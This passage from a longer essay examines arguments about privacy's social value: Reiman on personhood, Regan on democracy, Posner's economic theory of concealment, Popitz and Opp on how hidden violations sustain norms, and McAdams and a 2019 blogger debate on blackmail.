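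Reiman reverses Thomson's order of explanation by arguing that rights over one's body and belongings depend on privacy. In his account, a person must think of her body and belongings as hers before she can have rights over them, and privacy is the social ritual that teaches her to do so. When others leave a child alone with her thoughts, they show her that the thoughts are hers, and they continue to confirm this when she is an adult. On this view, a peeping tom insults his victim even if she never finds out and he never uses what he sees. As evidence, Reiman observes that prisons and similar institutions break down inmates' sense of self by denying them any privacy.

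The argument that privacy creates persons is the only one here that, if correct, would directly support the strongest claim, that no society can exist without privacy. But prison inmates lose their freedom, possessions and families along with their privacy, so their distress does not show which loss harms them. Reiman also observes that monasteries, armies and communist cells generally lack privacy, because their members are supposed to belong to something larger. These organisations can last a long time and cooperate closely, which suggests that adults can get by with very little privacy, at least in groups that do not prize independence. However, they recruit people who grew up elsewhere, so they can't show whether children could become persons without privacy.

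### Democracy and the public good

Reiman also thought that elections lose their point if voters can't form their own views, because voting then merely ratifies convention. The political scientist Priscilla Regan's defence of privacy in *Legislating Privacy* (1995) depends less on the inner life. After studying how the United States Congress made privacy law, she concluded that treating privacy as an individual right gave legislators a poor basis for protecting it. She argued that privacy also has common, public and collective value.

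She called privacy a common value because people who disagree about much else all want some of it. Barrington Moore compared a wide range of societies and concluded that at least the desire for privacy is "a panhuman trait", although he found little actual privacy where technology and social organisation were minimal. A universal desire for privacy gives politicians a reason to care about it, but doesn't show that society needs it, since people also want things society could manage without, such as sugar.

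According to *Regulatory provisions for privacy protection*, Regan sees collective value in privacy because it is hard to provide it to one person without others enjoying it too, partly owing to the way communication systems work. An email service that stops scanning messages, for example, protects everyone who writes to its customers. *Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) connects this with the economics of goods that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. Standard theory predicts that people will leave others to provide such goods. In experiments, people contribute well above that prediction, and communication and sanctions can help, so Fairfield and Engel think communities could protect privacy without heavy-handed regulation.

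Collective value explains why individuals acting alone may protect too little privacy, as when the students at MIT gave up their friends' privacy for a small reward. But privacy can have collective value within a group without being worth protecting. Members of a criminal gang, for example, depend on one another for secrecy because one informer can expose them all, but the rest of society would want them to fail.

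Regan's claim about the public value of privacy is the most directly relevant to democracy. She argued that a political community needs its members to have something in common. The more people know about one another's lives and thoughts, the more different they seem, and the harder it is to think of them as one public. So democracy may need privacy to keep some of those differences out of sight. The anthropologist Robert Murphy made a similar point much more strongly: "Society could not perdure if people knew too much of one another."

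Goldfus, in *Privacy and the Common Good*, objects that people who meet only over what they have in common tend to become more extreme, and more hostile when they encounter someone different. Too much privacy could therefore divide a public as badly as too little. Goldfus notes that the evidence that like-minded company has this effect is much stronger than the evidence that social media causes it.

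The objection is stronger against some kinds of privacy than others. People can seek out those who share their politics only if they know other people's politics, so colleagues who never discuss how they vote may mix more than colleagues who do. But they also never learn that a helpful colleague votes for the other side. Regan needs evidence about which effect is larger, because neither she nor Goldfus can settle that by reasoning about commonality. If Regan is right, her argument supports the claim that democracies need privacy. It could extend to any society that depends on strangers regarding one another as fellow members, but it would be harder to apply to a village whose members already know one another's differences.

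Kasper defines a social good as something "necessary for the functioning of society" and counts privacy as one. She draws on Moore's view that modern society would stop functioning without science, scholarship and the arts, and that people need privacy to learn and do this work. She also argues that groups need their members to spend time apart as well as together, because constant company becomes irritating or oppressive. The sociologist Barry Schwartz suggested that privacy rules hold a group together by letting its members regularly stop interacting.

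These arguments give good reasons to think that people need breaks from one another, but they do not show that society stops functioning when those breaks are short or recorded. Moore's point about skilled work applies to modern economies, and he said that the need for privacy varies between societies. Kasper adds that too much privacy also does harm, by isolating people and helping to conceal crime. Her evidence mostly supports the claim that society works worse with too little privacy, but it does not establish how much privacy is needed.

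Someone who values privacy only for its benefits to society has to accept that other social benefits will sometimes outweigh it. A prison governor, for example, could agree with everything Regan wrote about democracy and still read inmates' letters to stop drug smuggling. *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right* (Solove, 2011) discusses the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who describes privacy as a licence that society grants, exempting certain acts from scrutiny, and denies that it overrides all other concerns for the common good. Simon adds that many people who distrust the state as an observer also want it to regulate business and provide welfare, which it can hardly do without knowing a good deal about people.

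## The argument that privacy hides what others would object to

Philosophers who defend privacy mostly ask what people lose without it, but Richard Posner, an American law professor who became a federal judge, asked how it harms others. When an employer, a lender or a fiancée is deciding whether to deal with a man, the facts that would settle the decision are often ones he would rather hide. Posner thought the law should generally let them find out those facts.

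### Posner's theory of concealment

Posner published the theory at length in *The Right of Privacy* (1977) and more briefly in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978). He sets aside the dispute over how to define privacy and considers only one part of it, the concealment of information. Some people will pay to hide a fact and others will pay to discover it, so privacy and prying are both economic goods. An economist could treat the desire for them as a taste, like a taste for beer, but Posner thinks economics cannot analyse tastes, so he assumes that people want privacy and prying only for what they can gain from them. He leaves readers to judge whether this assumption is realistic enough.

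Prying helps people choose whom to deal with. A lender wants to know about a borrower's debts, and most people want to know whether a potential friend is generous and can keep a secret. Posner even defends the gossip columns that alarmed Warren and Brandeis. He thinks readers learn from them how successful people live and what ruins them, in less time than it would take to watch the neighbours.

Posner's main argument is that people "sell" themselves as workers, business partners and spouses, much as merchants sell goods, and the law doesn't let merchants misdescribe their goods. A man selling a house with a cellar that floods, for example, learned about the flooding just by living there. A duty to tell buyers wouldn't discourage owners from finding out such things, while his silence could cost the buyer a lot. Posner sees the same problem when a worker hides a serious illness from an employer,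 or a man hides his sterility from his fiancée. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), he calls hiding facts to get better terms in marriage, business or a relative's will "a species of fraud."

He wants people to be free to ask around about new acquaintances. He does not want a law that makes everyone confess their faults to people they meet, which he considers impractical. He responds to Brandeis's "right to be let alone" by saying that few people want to be let alone, and that most want to influence others by choosing which facts to disclose.

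### The secrets Posner would protect

Some information is expensive to produce, and people would stop producing it if they had to give it away. On this reasoning, someone who spends a year working out which farms have copper under them should be allowed to buy one without telling the farmer. The law protects trade secrets for the same reason. Posner concluded that businesses usually have a better claim to secrecy than individuals do, and complained that American legislators in the 1970s were moving in the opposite direction.

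Posner also defends the privacy of conversations. If Carl had a right to hear whatever Anna tells Ben about him, Anna would speak less frankly, so Ben would learn less and soon Carl would learn little too. Posner cites a US law that lets students read their letters of recommendation unless they waive the right. Most waive it because they know that recipients learn nothing worthwhile from a letter the student can read. He suggests that people in small-scale societies speak more formally because someone is usually listening. He would still allow limited eavesdropping on criminal conspirators, since making them afraid to talk is an advantage.

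Nudity is another exception. Pomona College's *Economic Analysis of Privacy*, a set of philosophy course notes, gives the example of a man in the shower. Nobody gets a worse bargain by not knowing what he looks like naked. Anyone who wants to know can easily find him and make him an offer, though he will probably refuse.

Under this theory, the law would therefore protect business secrets and private conversations but leave most facts about people open to discovery. Posner thinks judges had already reached roughly this position. When General Motors investigated its critic Ralph Nader, a court accepted that the company could have him followed and question his acquaintances. Posner would expect a court to stop the company from using such methods to steal the ideas in Nader's next speech. The example fits his theory awkwardly because General Motors wanted to discredit Nader, not decide whether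 to hire him or lend him money. Posner could reply that the public had to decide whether to trust Nader, but then the public depended on a hostile company to choose what people heard about him.

Posner's defence of private conversation is an argument that society works worse without some privacy. It has the advantage of not depending on any special value in intimacy or personhood, so it would still apply if Anna and Ben were two accountants discussing a client.

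The assumption that people want privacy only as a means is harder to accept. Posner supports it by pointing to passengers who happily tell strangers on aeroplanes about themselves but hold back with friends and colleagues, who could use the information. He explains secrecy about income by the wish to get credit, or to avoid thieves and begging relatives. But many people in Lin's experiment kept their income private even when revealing it had no consequences. Posner could say that they were following a habit that benefits them elsewhere. By the time of *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), he recognised a "pure" interest in concealment alongside the instrumental one. A woman might be upset to learn that a stranger in a remote country had seen secretly taken nude photographs of her before someone destroyed them, even if nothing else happened to her. Pomona College's *Posner on privacy* makes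 the related point that a theory about the uses of privacy cannot contradict someone who values it for its own sake.

### Epstein on free societies and Hanson on hypocrisy

The legal scholar Richard Epstein doubts that privacy rights are fundamental. He thinks that if they exist at all, they rank below property rights and the right to keep out trespassers, and that a free society can do without them. His view resembles Thomson's attempt to reduce privacy to other rights, but it is a claim about what societies need. Someone can accept it and still object to state surveillance. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, criticised Posner's support for mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, arguing that the programmes violated people's rights to life, liberty and property.

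Property rights give people a good deal of privacy, since a homeowner can shut the door. They protect it less well when somebody else owns the record. Google held the location data in *Chatrie*, and a rule that let owners do as they liked with their records would have let Google hand the data over. Epstein may be right that a free society could manage without a separate right to privacy, but that leaves open whether it could manage if officials could see everything.

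The economist Robin Hanson offers an evolutionary reason to be suspicious of privacy in his essay *Homo Hypocritus*. Many biologists think primates evolved big brains to handle alliances and rivalries. But anthropologists report that nomadic foragers have strict norms in favour of sharing food and against violence, bragging and giving orders. If everyone enforced those norms consistently, skill at scheming would bring few rewards, so Hanson asks why humans kept large brains that use so much energy.

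Hanson's answer is that norms have vague edges, and clever people profit from them. A hunter may give away plenty of meat but keep the best cut, for instance, and then argue that he has shared. Hanson lists five methods:

- seeking advantage through acts that no norm covers
- staying just inside the limits of a norm
- influencing whether witnesses report an act
- arguing that the act did not break the norm
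- forming alliances over how the group will interpret doubtful acts

Most groups also disapprove of deliberately evading norms, so people benefit from fooling themselves about what they are doing. In *Homo Hypocritus Signals*, Hanson suggests that people consciously support norms against bragging while unconsciously showing off.

If Hanson is right, privacy helps with this evasion, because someone who is unseen has no witnesses to persuade. People would also sincerely defend privacy on much nobler grounds. But his evidence is mainly about brain size, group size and the vagueness of rules such as those on incest and sorcery, and little of it concerns privacy. Most of the methods of evasion he describes work in full view. For example, a hunter who takes the best cut of meat needs a good argument more than he needs concealment.

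*Privacy rights and cognitive bias*, another post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simpler evolutionary explanation. Suppose everyone would be better off if all information flowed freely. Each person would do better still by hiding his own facts while others revealed theirs, so everyone hides and ends up worse off. In this prisoner's dilemma, evolution might have given people a bias towards privacy. The explanation works only if free flow is best for everyone, which Posner and his critics disagree about.

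In *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology*, Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) propose that humans evolved to control who learns facts that affect their survival and reproduction. They tested this in two studies, in which 425 and 120 Americans judged short invented stories. Participants' judgements about privacy depended on whether someone had obtained the information on purpose, how far it had spread, and where the recipient stood in the characters' shared social network. This suggests that people judge intrusions partly by the damage the information could do as it spreads. That is as consistent with people hiding a weakness from an enemy as with people hiding a theft.

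### Four kinds of concealed fact

Whether concealment harms anyone depends on what someone hides and from whom. People hide plans to harm others, broken promises, facts that others would judge unfairly, and facts that are nobody else's business.

Suppose two roofing firms secretly agree which of them will bid low for a school's contract and which will bid high. Both expect to profit, the school pays too much, and an honest competitor may be put off bidding. Nobody outside the agreement gains from its secrecy. But investigators don't know in advance which roofers' conversations to monitor, so a search for bid-rigging can expose many people who aren't involved in it.

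Hiding information can also protect people from those who would harm or exploit them. In *Judge Posner's Surveillance Argument Would Not Withstand An Economic Analysis*, Calo (2013) answered Posner's call for more surveillance after the Boston Marathon bombing by pointing out that privacy helps victims of domestic violence live without fear, helps children avoid predators online and keeps elderly people off marketers' "sucker lists". The last example conflicts directly with Posner's 1978 article, in which he argued that magazines should be free to sell their subscriber lists because the information was too trivial for its sale to harm subscribers much.

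Posner's theory fits broken promises best. A builder promises his business partner that he will take no private jobs, then does them at weekends with the firm's tools. He gains, and so perhaps do his weekend customers, who pay less. His partner loses work, equipment and the chance to renegotiate or leave, so the word "fraud" seems fair. But the partner is entitled to the truth because of the promise, and the builder made no promise to the neighbours. Hiding the jobs from the neighbours does them little harm unless they are thinking of doing business with him.

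A woman with well-controlled epilepsy applies for a desk job, and the manager wrongly believes that people with epilepsy can't do office work. If she says nothing, she gets the job and the firm gets a good worker. The next candidate loses out on a job they would have got only because of the manager's mistake. If the job were driving a bus and her seizures were not under control, her silence would endanger passengers, and Posner's view would be much easier to defend.

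Econlib reports that Posner would keep a patient's medical history from the curious but would not help her hide it from a health insurer. If she hides an expensive illness, other customers may pay higher premiums, so she gains at their expense. But insurance exists partly to spread the costs of bad luck, and an insurer that knew everyone's future illnesses could charge each customer nearly the full cost of their own. Whether her silence cheats the other customers depends on what they agreed to share, and people disagree about that.

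What a woman looks like undressed is nobody else's business. If she keeps a stranger from seeing nude photographs of her, she gains and he loses only a pleasure he had no claim to. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner grants that if the stranger threatened to publish the pictures, she could resist without misleading anyone. Posner thus accepts that some people have a strong practical reason for concealment and no dishonest motive.

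Whether hiding a fact resembles fraud can depend on who it is hidden from. A man's sterility may matter a great deal to his fiancée but is none of his colleagues' business. This makes it hard to say how much concealment resembles fraud. The surveys of secrecy don't settle the question, because their categories don't record whether people were hiding a secret from the person it had wronged.

### Unfair audiences and misleading facts

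Posner's comparison with the flooded cellar assumes that the person who learns a fact will make a better decision, but people often punish traits that harm nobody. A writer at Econlib says he would lean towards legalizing blackmail if most blackmailers threatened to report bank robbers, since they would act as a sort of private police, but he suspects that most blackmail concerns sex, gender and drugs. That is a guess, but a blackmailer's profit does depend on how badly people would react to a secret, which can have little to do with how much harm the secret does.

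The norm can also be a bad one. Schneier on Security describes how the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s might have gone with today's surveillance. Police would have found the illegal bars, people would have talked less about the harms of the ban, and the law might still be in force. Bad norms can also persist without police. In *Privacy and Policy*, Hanson imagines a society where nearly everyone wears a hat, and most of those who refuse are people others avoid for other reasons. A sensible person who thinks hats are stupid will still wear one so as not to resemble them. Hanson thinks less privacy could make such norms more common, though he expects fewer of them where many attractive, intelligent people enjoy defying convention.

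Facts can mislead as well. A parent who reads only the angriest email a teacher sent in ten years learns something true but ends up with a less accurate idea of the teacher. Posner could recommend reading the other emails too, but few parents would, and he himself explains gossip columns by saying that people's time has become too valuable to spend on watching others closely. If attention is scarce, people will judge from fragments. According to Pomona College's notes on a later class, keeping the full truth from someone does not always manipulate him. The teacher who would rather not have that email passed around, for example, may be trying to prevent a false impression.

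The philosopher Tony Doyle argues that Posner's conception of privacy is too narrow for the "new panopticon" of digital records. Posner had in mind a person with a discreditable secret and somebody who needs to know it. But a company or a state can record everyone's purchases, movements and messages without planning to deal with any of those people, and find a use for the records later. Doyle also rejects Posner's support for sweeping surveillance of Americans' electronic communications to fight terrorism. The Mises Institute quotes Posner as saying that anyone who emptied his phone would find a picture of his cat, some phone numbers and some emails. This is weak evidence that other people have nothing legitimate to hide, because a federal judge with life tenure has less to fear from a stranger's disapproval than a teacher on a one-year contract.

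### Whether people who overreact pay for their mistakes

Posner answered worries about prejudice by arguing that people who overreact are hurt by their own mistakes. He applied similar reasoning to credit. In the 1970s American law barred credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than 14 years old. Posner objected that this would make sense only if the bureaus regularly sold lenders nearly worthless information, and he found such irrationality implausible.

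Posner's answer is partly right. Suppose the applicant with epilepsy would be worth $3,000 a year more to the firm than the next candidate. A manager who rejects her out of fear costs the firm that much, and a competitor without his fears can hire her and take the profit. With enough such competitors, fearful firms lose business and she finds work fairly quickly. Posner's argument requires only that some employers are reasonable, can tell that she is a good worker, and can expand.

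But she loses money too. She may spend months unemployed, and if most employers share the fear, the one who hires her can offer less than she is worth. The manager may never discover his mistake, because he never sees the work she would have done. The $3,000 loss may also fall on the firm's owners rather than on him. And if customers or colleagues share the prejudice, an employer who judged her correctly could still lose money by hiring her.

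Competition corrects errors only when someone has a chance to notice them, and some mistaken beliefs produce evidence that seems to confirm them. *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (Strahilevitz, 2008) describes waiters who expect Black diners to tip badly. If the waiters therefore give these diners worse service, the diners may well tip poorly, and the waiters will think they were right.

Outside markets, people who overreact can lose almost nothing by it. A villager who drops one acquaintance out of fifty hardly notices, but if all fifty of a person's acquaintances drop her, she has nobody left. A voter who rejects a candidate because of an old love affair bears only a tiny share of the harm if the result is a worse government. Where the state punishes homosexuality, a neighbour who reports a gay man may lose nothing at all, and no competing employer can get the man out of prison.

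However, more privacy does not always protect people from prejudice. The waiters also practise statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group because the individual facts are hidden. Strahilevitz thinks this explains more of such behaviour than racial hostility does. One of his reasons is that some African-American nannies are reluctant to work for African-American parents, which is hard to explain as hostility towards their own group. When employers can't see individual facts, they may rely more on race, as critics fear they do when the law hides criminal records. Other people's privacy can then harm a reliable applicant from a distrusted group.

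She could volunteer the facts herself, but that puts pressure on everyone else to do the same. Hanson points out that if most people published their school grades, others would assume that anyone who didn't had bad ones. The firm in Lin's simulation learned little from refusals, but a refusal would reveal more if nearly everyone with a good record disclosed it.

### From harmful secrets to privacy as a whole

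*Privacy rights and cognitive bias* goes beyond harmful secrets and argues that privacy must on balance be bad for law enforcement, because it makes both good and bad laws harder to enforce and most laws are good. But counting laws does not settle this. A single law against homosexuality or a political party can do more damage than leaving a hundred parking rules unenforced, and many people would obey the good laws without being watched. Privacy also affects more than law enforcement.

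The critics are more cautious than their best-known lines suggest. Hanson calls secrets the main cause of economic inefficiency and social injustice, but he also says that people are "vastly ignorant" about the costs and benefits of privacy, and he recommends small steps that leave room to experiment. In Big Think's interview *Judge Richard Posner*, Posner calls privacy "greatly overrated" as a social good, then admits to exaggerating somewhat and calls it "very much a double-edged sword".

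The rigged bid and the builder's weekend jobs show that some privacy harms society. But in his 1978 article, Posner does not try to weigh such losses against the frank conversations he wants to protect and the jobs and freedom that harmless people keep by concealing things about themselves. Without that comparison, he cannot show that privacy is harmful on balance.

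## The argument that norms last because many violations go unseen

Posner counts a hidden wrong as a loss to anyone who would have acted differently if they had known about it. But keeping wrongs hidden may also benefit people who had nothing to do with them. If everyone could see how often others break a rule, many might stop keeping it. Several sociologists have therefore argued that useful rules last partly because people don't know how many others break them.

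### Ignorance and leeway

In *Some social functions of ignorance*, Moore and Tumin (1949) questioned the assumption that ignorance is always a defect. They argued that it can keep clients dependent on a specialist, protect traditional values from comparison with alternatives, and make people try harder when they are unsure of success. In one of their examples, a firm pays employees of similar rank differently, without reasons that all of them would accept, and the employees get on better when they don't know one another's salaries.

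Secret pay scales give the firm a quieter office, but the worst-paid employee loses the fact she needs in order to ask for a raise. Schneider (1962), in *The role of the category of ignorance in sociological theory*, later proposed conditions under which people with democratic sympathies could agree that ignorance does good. One reasonable test, which secret pay scales would often fail, is whether those kept ignorant would still approve once they learned the truth.

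Robert Merton, another American sociologist, made a related argument about roles in the 1957 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A teacher answers to pupils, parents, a head and a school board, who want different things from her. If all of them could watch every lesson, she would constantly disappoint someone who could complain. Merton also thought that people's abilities and circumstances vary too much for anyone to meet all the demands of a role all the time. Every group therefore allows some leeway, which full observation would remove. He concluded that privacy is necessary for social structures to work well, and is more than a personal taste.

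That is close to saying that society cannot function without privacy, but the argument supports a weaker claim, because leeway can also come from tolerance. Parents who watched lessons all year might learn that good teachers sometimes lose their temper, and stop complaining about it. Merton also thought that too little visibility does harm, because people in authority need to know what is going on.

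### Popitz on what happens when everyone is found out

Popitz (1968), in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the preventive effect of not knowing"), turned these ideas into a theory of how norms collapse. Heinrich Popitz was a German sociologist, and he borrowed his opening picture from the novelist Thackeray, who imagined a world in which every wrongdoer is found out and whipped. The schoolboys are whipped first, then their teachers, then the headmaster, and eventually nobody has the strength to go on. Popitz's mechanism works roughly like this:

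1. Most people accept a rule, and the rule is useful.
2. Many of them break it now and then, but others see only a few of these violations, so people overestimate how well everyone else behaves.
3. Because the known violations are few, the group can afford to punish them, and each punishment marks the offender as an exception.
4. Something then exposes the rest. If the group tries to punish everybody, the cost becomes unbearable and punishment stops being shameful, since the neighbours are getting it too. If it lets most offenders go, everyone can see that the rule has little behind it.
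5. In both cases more people break the rule, and fewer think they ought to keep it.

The fourth step is that punishment works only "as long as the majority does not get what it deserves," a line quoted in the German political blog Blog der Republik.

Suppose 2,000 people a day ride a city's trams without paying, and the tram company can process only 50 fines a day. While it catches only 50 fare dodgers a day, it can fine everyone it catches. If new cameras identify all 2,000, it can still fine only 50. A dodger's chance of a fine is one in forty either way, but the cameras make this obvious.

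Such limits are realistic. *The Selectivity of Legal Sanctions* (1976), a study of shoplifting in Germany, found that department stores, police and courts ignored most cases and prosecuted very selectively. The stores' ignorance was partly a commercial choice, because most precautions against theft would have interfered with displaying goods temptingly.

Popitz was also right that many violations stay hidden. In the 1930s, the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland questioned his middle-class students and found that almost all had stolen something at least once, according to *Discovery of Hidden Crime* (Kivivuori, 2011), a history of surveys that ask people about their own offences.

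The last step is more open to dispute. People who learn that others break a rule may start breaking it too, either because they decide punishment is unlikely or because they followed the rule only as long as others did. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, ran an experiment on how violations spread that bears on both explanations. But learning of violations can also make people angry enough to defend the rule.

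### When exposure strengthens a norm

In *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp compares two cases to show that Popitz's last step does not always follow. The first is fare-dodging, where he expects news of widespread cheating to produce more cheating. The second is the sexual abuse of children by clergy, which became a major scandal in Germany in 2010. People had believed such abuse was rare, and it was rarely punished. According to Opp, when people learned how common it was, the norm against it grew stronger and punishment increased.

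Opp explains the difference by how useful people think the norm is. In his model, other people's violations influence someone only by changing that person's own reasons: how far they accept the norm, what punishment they expect, what they could gain by breaking it, and how much they like to behave as others do. News of a violation also makes people think harder about the costs and benefits of the behaviour. This may persuade them that the rule against jaywalking does little good, while news of child abuse reminds them why the rule against it exists.

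Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because fares are useful too. Without them there might be no trams. Temptation probably also matters, since most passengers would like a free ride, while very few people who read about abusive priests want to imitate them. Popitz could also reply that his argument is about rules that many ordinary people break, and that the priests were a small group whom everyone else could condemn. But this reply doesn't answer Opp's more serious point. The norm against abuse kept its good reputation for years while children suffered, so a norm's survival is a poor measure of whether ignorance did any good.

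Ignorance can also weaken enforcement. Groeber and Rauhut (2009), in *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, built a model in which paid inspectors, such as ticket inspectors or doping testers, enforce the rule. A person breaks it when

b − s·p − e − c > 0.

Here b is the benefit of breaking the rule, s the punishment, p the chance of detection, e the effort of hiding the violation and c the person's moral discomfort. Inspectors earn a reward for each violator they catch, but searching takes effort. If they believe nearly everyone is honest, they search less, p falls, and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile for more people.

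In this model, making inspectors more suspicious always reduces violations, and making everyone else more suspicious usually does too. Groeber and Rauhut conclude that ignorance encourages violations when paid outsiders enforce a rule, though ignorance may still help when group members enforce the rule on one another. However, their model treats each person's moral discomfort as fixed, whereas Popitz feared that exposure would reduce it. The model therefore shows a real harm from ignorance, but we can't use it to judge whether that harm is larger than the benefit Popitz had in mind.

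### Things everyone knows and nobody mentions

Popitz wrote about violations that people don't know about, while the philosopher Thomas Nagel was interested in facts that people may know but leave unsaid. In *Concealment and Exposure* (2002), Nagel argues that civilisation depends on conventions of reticence, which keep most of our unruly inner lives out of a limited public space. In one of his examples, two writers meet at a party soon after one has published a hostile review of the other's book. Both know about the review, but they talk about something else. Neither is deceived, and they can stay in the same room and continue to work in the same profession.

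Nagel thinks these conventions let people with conflicting values live together peacefully. He also thinks exposure damages a person even if nobody disapproves of what it reveals. A chairwoman whose committee had just read her private fantasies might find it hard to run the meeting, however ordinary the fantasies were.

Reticence may be a way out of Popitz's fourth step. If nobody raises the subject, a group can know that many of its members break a rule without having to either punish them all or openly give up on the rule. The overload begins when someone says aloud what the others have been politely ignoring, because they then have to respond. But people who suspected an abusive priest and said nothing were also being reticent. Reticence works well for bad reviews and private fantasies because keeping quiet about them doesn't leave a victim without help.

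### The 2019 debate about blackmail and fair judges

Bloggers applied these ideas to blackmail in a 2019 debate. Some wanted to legalise it, arguing that it would pay people to uncover bad behaviour and so discourage that behaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a blackmailer who has been paid has a strong incentive to keep the behaviour secret. He argued that blackmailers would also try to provoke misconduct, choose the most damaging facts, and force their victims into further wrongdoing. He went on to defend privacy in general.

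Part of this defence resembles Merton's. Norms conflict, so people sometimes have to break one whatever they do. A hospital manager may have to either turn away a sick child whose treatment is very expensive or risk bankrupting the hospital. Strangers who hear only that she turned away a child will be horrified, and she may be unable to explain herself without revealing other people's private affairs. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write norms that covered every such context and enforce them on everyone. He thinks it can even be right to hide a justified violation, so that the rule stays strong where breaking it would be wrong.

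Like Westin and Reiman, he thinks people need somewhere to let go and experiment without being judged. He adds that they need some money, time and energy that others can't see, because someone who knows exactly how much you have left can ask for all of it. Others can also push you to the limit of what you will put up with if they know exactly where that limit is.

Jessica Taylor, another participant, listed the assumptions she thought these arguments required. Many seemed to describe an unjust society, in which people look for scapegoats, punish by reflex and take whatever they can find. She pointed out that a just system of reward and punishment would do no worse with more information, because it could always ignore what it learned. She said she was testing Mowshowitz's reasons, not arguing against privacy.

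Taylor's point is correct if people behave the same way whether or not the judge can see them. Mowshowitz answered that people who expect a reward or punishment for everything they do or think will choose their actions and thoughts with the judges in mind, even if the judges are fair. This is signalling, or choosing an action for what it leads others to believe about you. Formal models show that signalling can leave everyone worse off.

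Imagine a fair editor who has to promote one of two reporters and can read every draft they write. A clumsy first draft is slight evidence of less skill, so she would be right to count it a little. Knowing this, both reporters stop trying the odd openings that usually fail but occasionally lead to the best article. The editor judges her reporters more accurately, but she publishes duller work. She could promise to ignore first drafts, but the reporters would have to believe her, and the easiest way to convince them is to not open the drafts at all.

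So Taylor is right about a judge who can commit herself to ignoring some facts and convince everyone that she will. Such a judge would be offering something very like privacy. Without that commitment, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, and it doesn't assume that anyone is corrupt.

His claim about resources is less secure. Taylor objected that even the highest tax rates fall well short of 100 percent. Another participant answered that taxes are only part of what others take. American colleges that base financial aid on need in effect charge richer families more, and hospital bills can take much of what remains. Taylor accepted that the total might be higher than she had thought. Mowshowitz added that the person asking might be a relative who needs an operation rather than a villain.

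But a woman who hides her savings from a brother who needs surgery keeps her freedom in a way that harms him, and he may have a fair claim to some of the money. She could also tell him what she has and refuse to give him all of it. The argument for hiding resources therefore depends on how hard it is to refuse openly, which varies a good deal across families and societies.

The participants also disagreed about who gains from more openness. Taylor thought openness about people's strategies would mostly help cooperative people, because they outnumber those who exploit them and currently know less about what is going on. One critic replied that if the wolf runs faster than Little Red Riding Hood, letting each see the other only gets her eaten. Information helps people who can act on it, as when a hundred members of a club see the accounts and expel the treasurer. But a tenant who learns that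 her landlord reads her messages may have nowhere else to live.

### Why banning blackmail also protects gossip

In *Group Norms, Gossip, and Blackmail* (1996), the legal scholar Richard McAdams assumes that people enjoy gossip, so someone who discovers a violation will normally tell others. He argues that if blackmail were legal, many people who discovered violations would instead sell their silence to the offender and keep the secret.

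It is unclear whether legalizing blackmail would deter people from breaking norms more or less than they are deterred now. In McAdams's model, a rational person breaks a norm when the benefit exceeds P × sc, where P is the chance that somebody finds out and sc is the harm the offender would suffer from the group's reaction. Legal blackmail raises P, because people can earn money by investigating. But it replaces sc with a payment that is usually smaller, since the two sides bargain and some offenders can't afford to pay the equivalent of sc.

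For example, if the chance of discovery is 10 percent and exposure would cost $5,000, the expected cost is $500. Suppose legal blackmail doubled the chance of discovery. If blackmailers typically charged $2,000, the expected cost would fall to $400, but if they charged $3,000, it would rise to $600.

McAdams is more confident about the effects of punishing people in private. Children would see fewer examples of what their neighbours condemn. Offenders would hear fewer people rebut their excuses, and a blackmailer may even prefer that they keep offending. The group would also spend less time discussing whether an act was wrong, and that discussion is how it adjusts its norms to new cases.

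McAdams then compares the effects of banning blackmail and allowing it. People disclose too much where it is illegal, because gossip is fun, and keep too many secrets where it is legal, because a blackmailer knows who will pay for silence while the people who would pay to learn the secret don't know it exists. He argues that informal norms can correct excessive disclosure better than excessive secrecy. Friends can reduce excessive gossip by disapproving of someone who repeats a confidence. A norm requiring disclosure would do less to restrain blackmailers, probably because their victims help them hide what they are doing.

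This is an argument for a moderate amount of privacy. It also seems to contradict Popitz, since McAdams wants people to see norms being enforced. But McAdams, too, thinks people stop feeling guilty when they believe nearly everyone does the same thing. Although a public scandal can show that people support a rule, a thousand at once can show the opposite. The two arguments are compatible if exposure strengthens a norm at first and weakens it after some point, though neither McAdams nor Popitz says where that point is.

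### Rewriting the norms instead

If most people break a rule, they could change the rule instead of hiding the violations. Someone in the 2019 debate imagined an office where people are supposed to work eight hours but actually work two, and asked what would happen if everyone could suddenly see this. They might start working harder, or they might agree on a two-hour day. They might keep pretending to work eight hours and mention the truth only to hurt an enemy. Or they might fill the other six hours with something that looks like work. Only agreeing on a two-hour day changes the norm to match what people do. Exposing only enemies is probably worse than the original secrecy, because when everyone breaks a rule, whoever enforces it can choose whom to punish.

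Criminologists have tried something like this in practice. Kivivuori describes how Nordic researchers in the 1960s used anonymous surveys to show that petty crime was very common. They argued that it was unfair to punish the few who got caught harshly, and they had some success in making criminal policy milder until the 1990s. Some of them worried that the surveys would encourage crime. Kivivuori doubts that a few surveys could have changed national crime rates, but he takes the worry seriously, partly because visitors to an American park stole more when a sign showed several thieves instead of one.

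Reports that crime was common did not always make people more lenient. In the United States, evidence that crime was normal also undermined the idea of treating offenders as patients, and Kivivuori thinks this unintentionally contributed to harsher punishment in the 1970s and 1980s. In the late 1990s, feminist researchers reported that 40 percent of women in Finland and 46 percent in Sweden had experienced violence or threats from men since the age of 15. These researchers used a broad definition of violence and wanted stricter norms. The early Nordic researchers had left violence out of their basic questionnaire. This history fits Opp's model fairly well, since similar reports that an offence is common can weaken a norm against petty theft and strengthen one against violence.

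The surveys also show a gap in Popitz's argument as a defence of privacy. A country can use an anonymous survey to learn how many people steal without identifying any of them. Each person keeps their privacy, but the public loses the ignorance that Popitz thought protected the norm. His argument is about keeping the total number of violations hidden, and individual privacy helps only because, without surveys, nobody can count the violations that go unseen.

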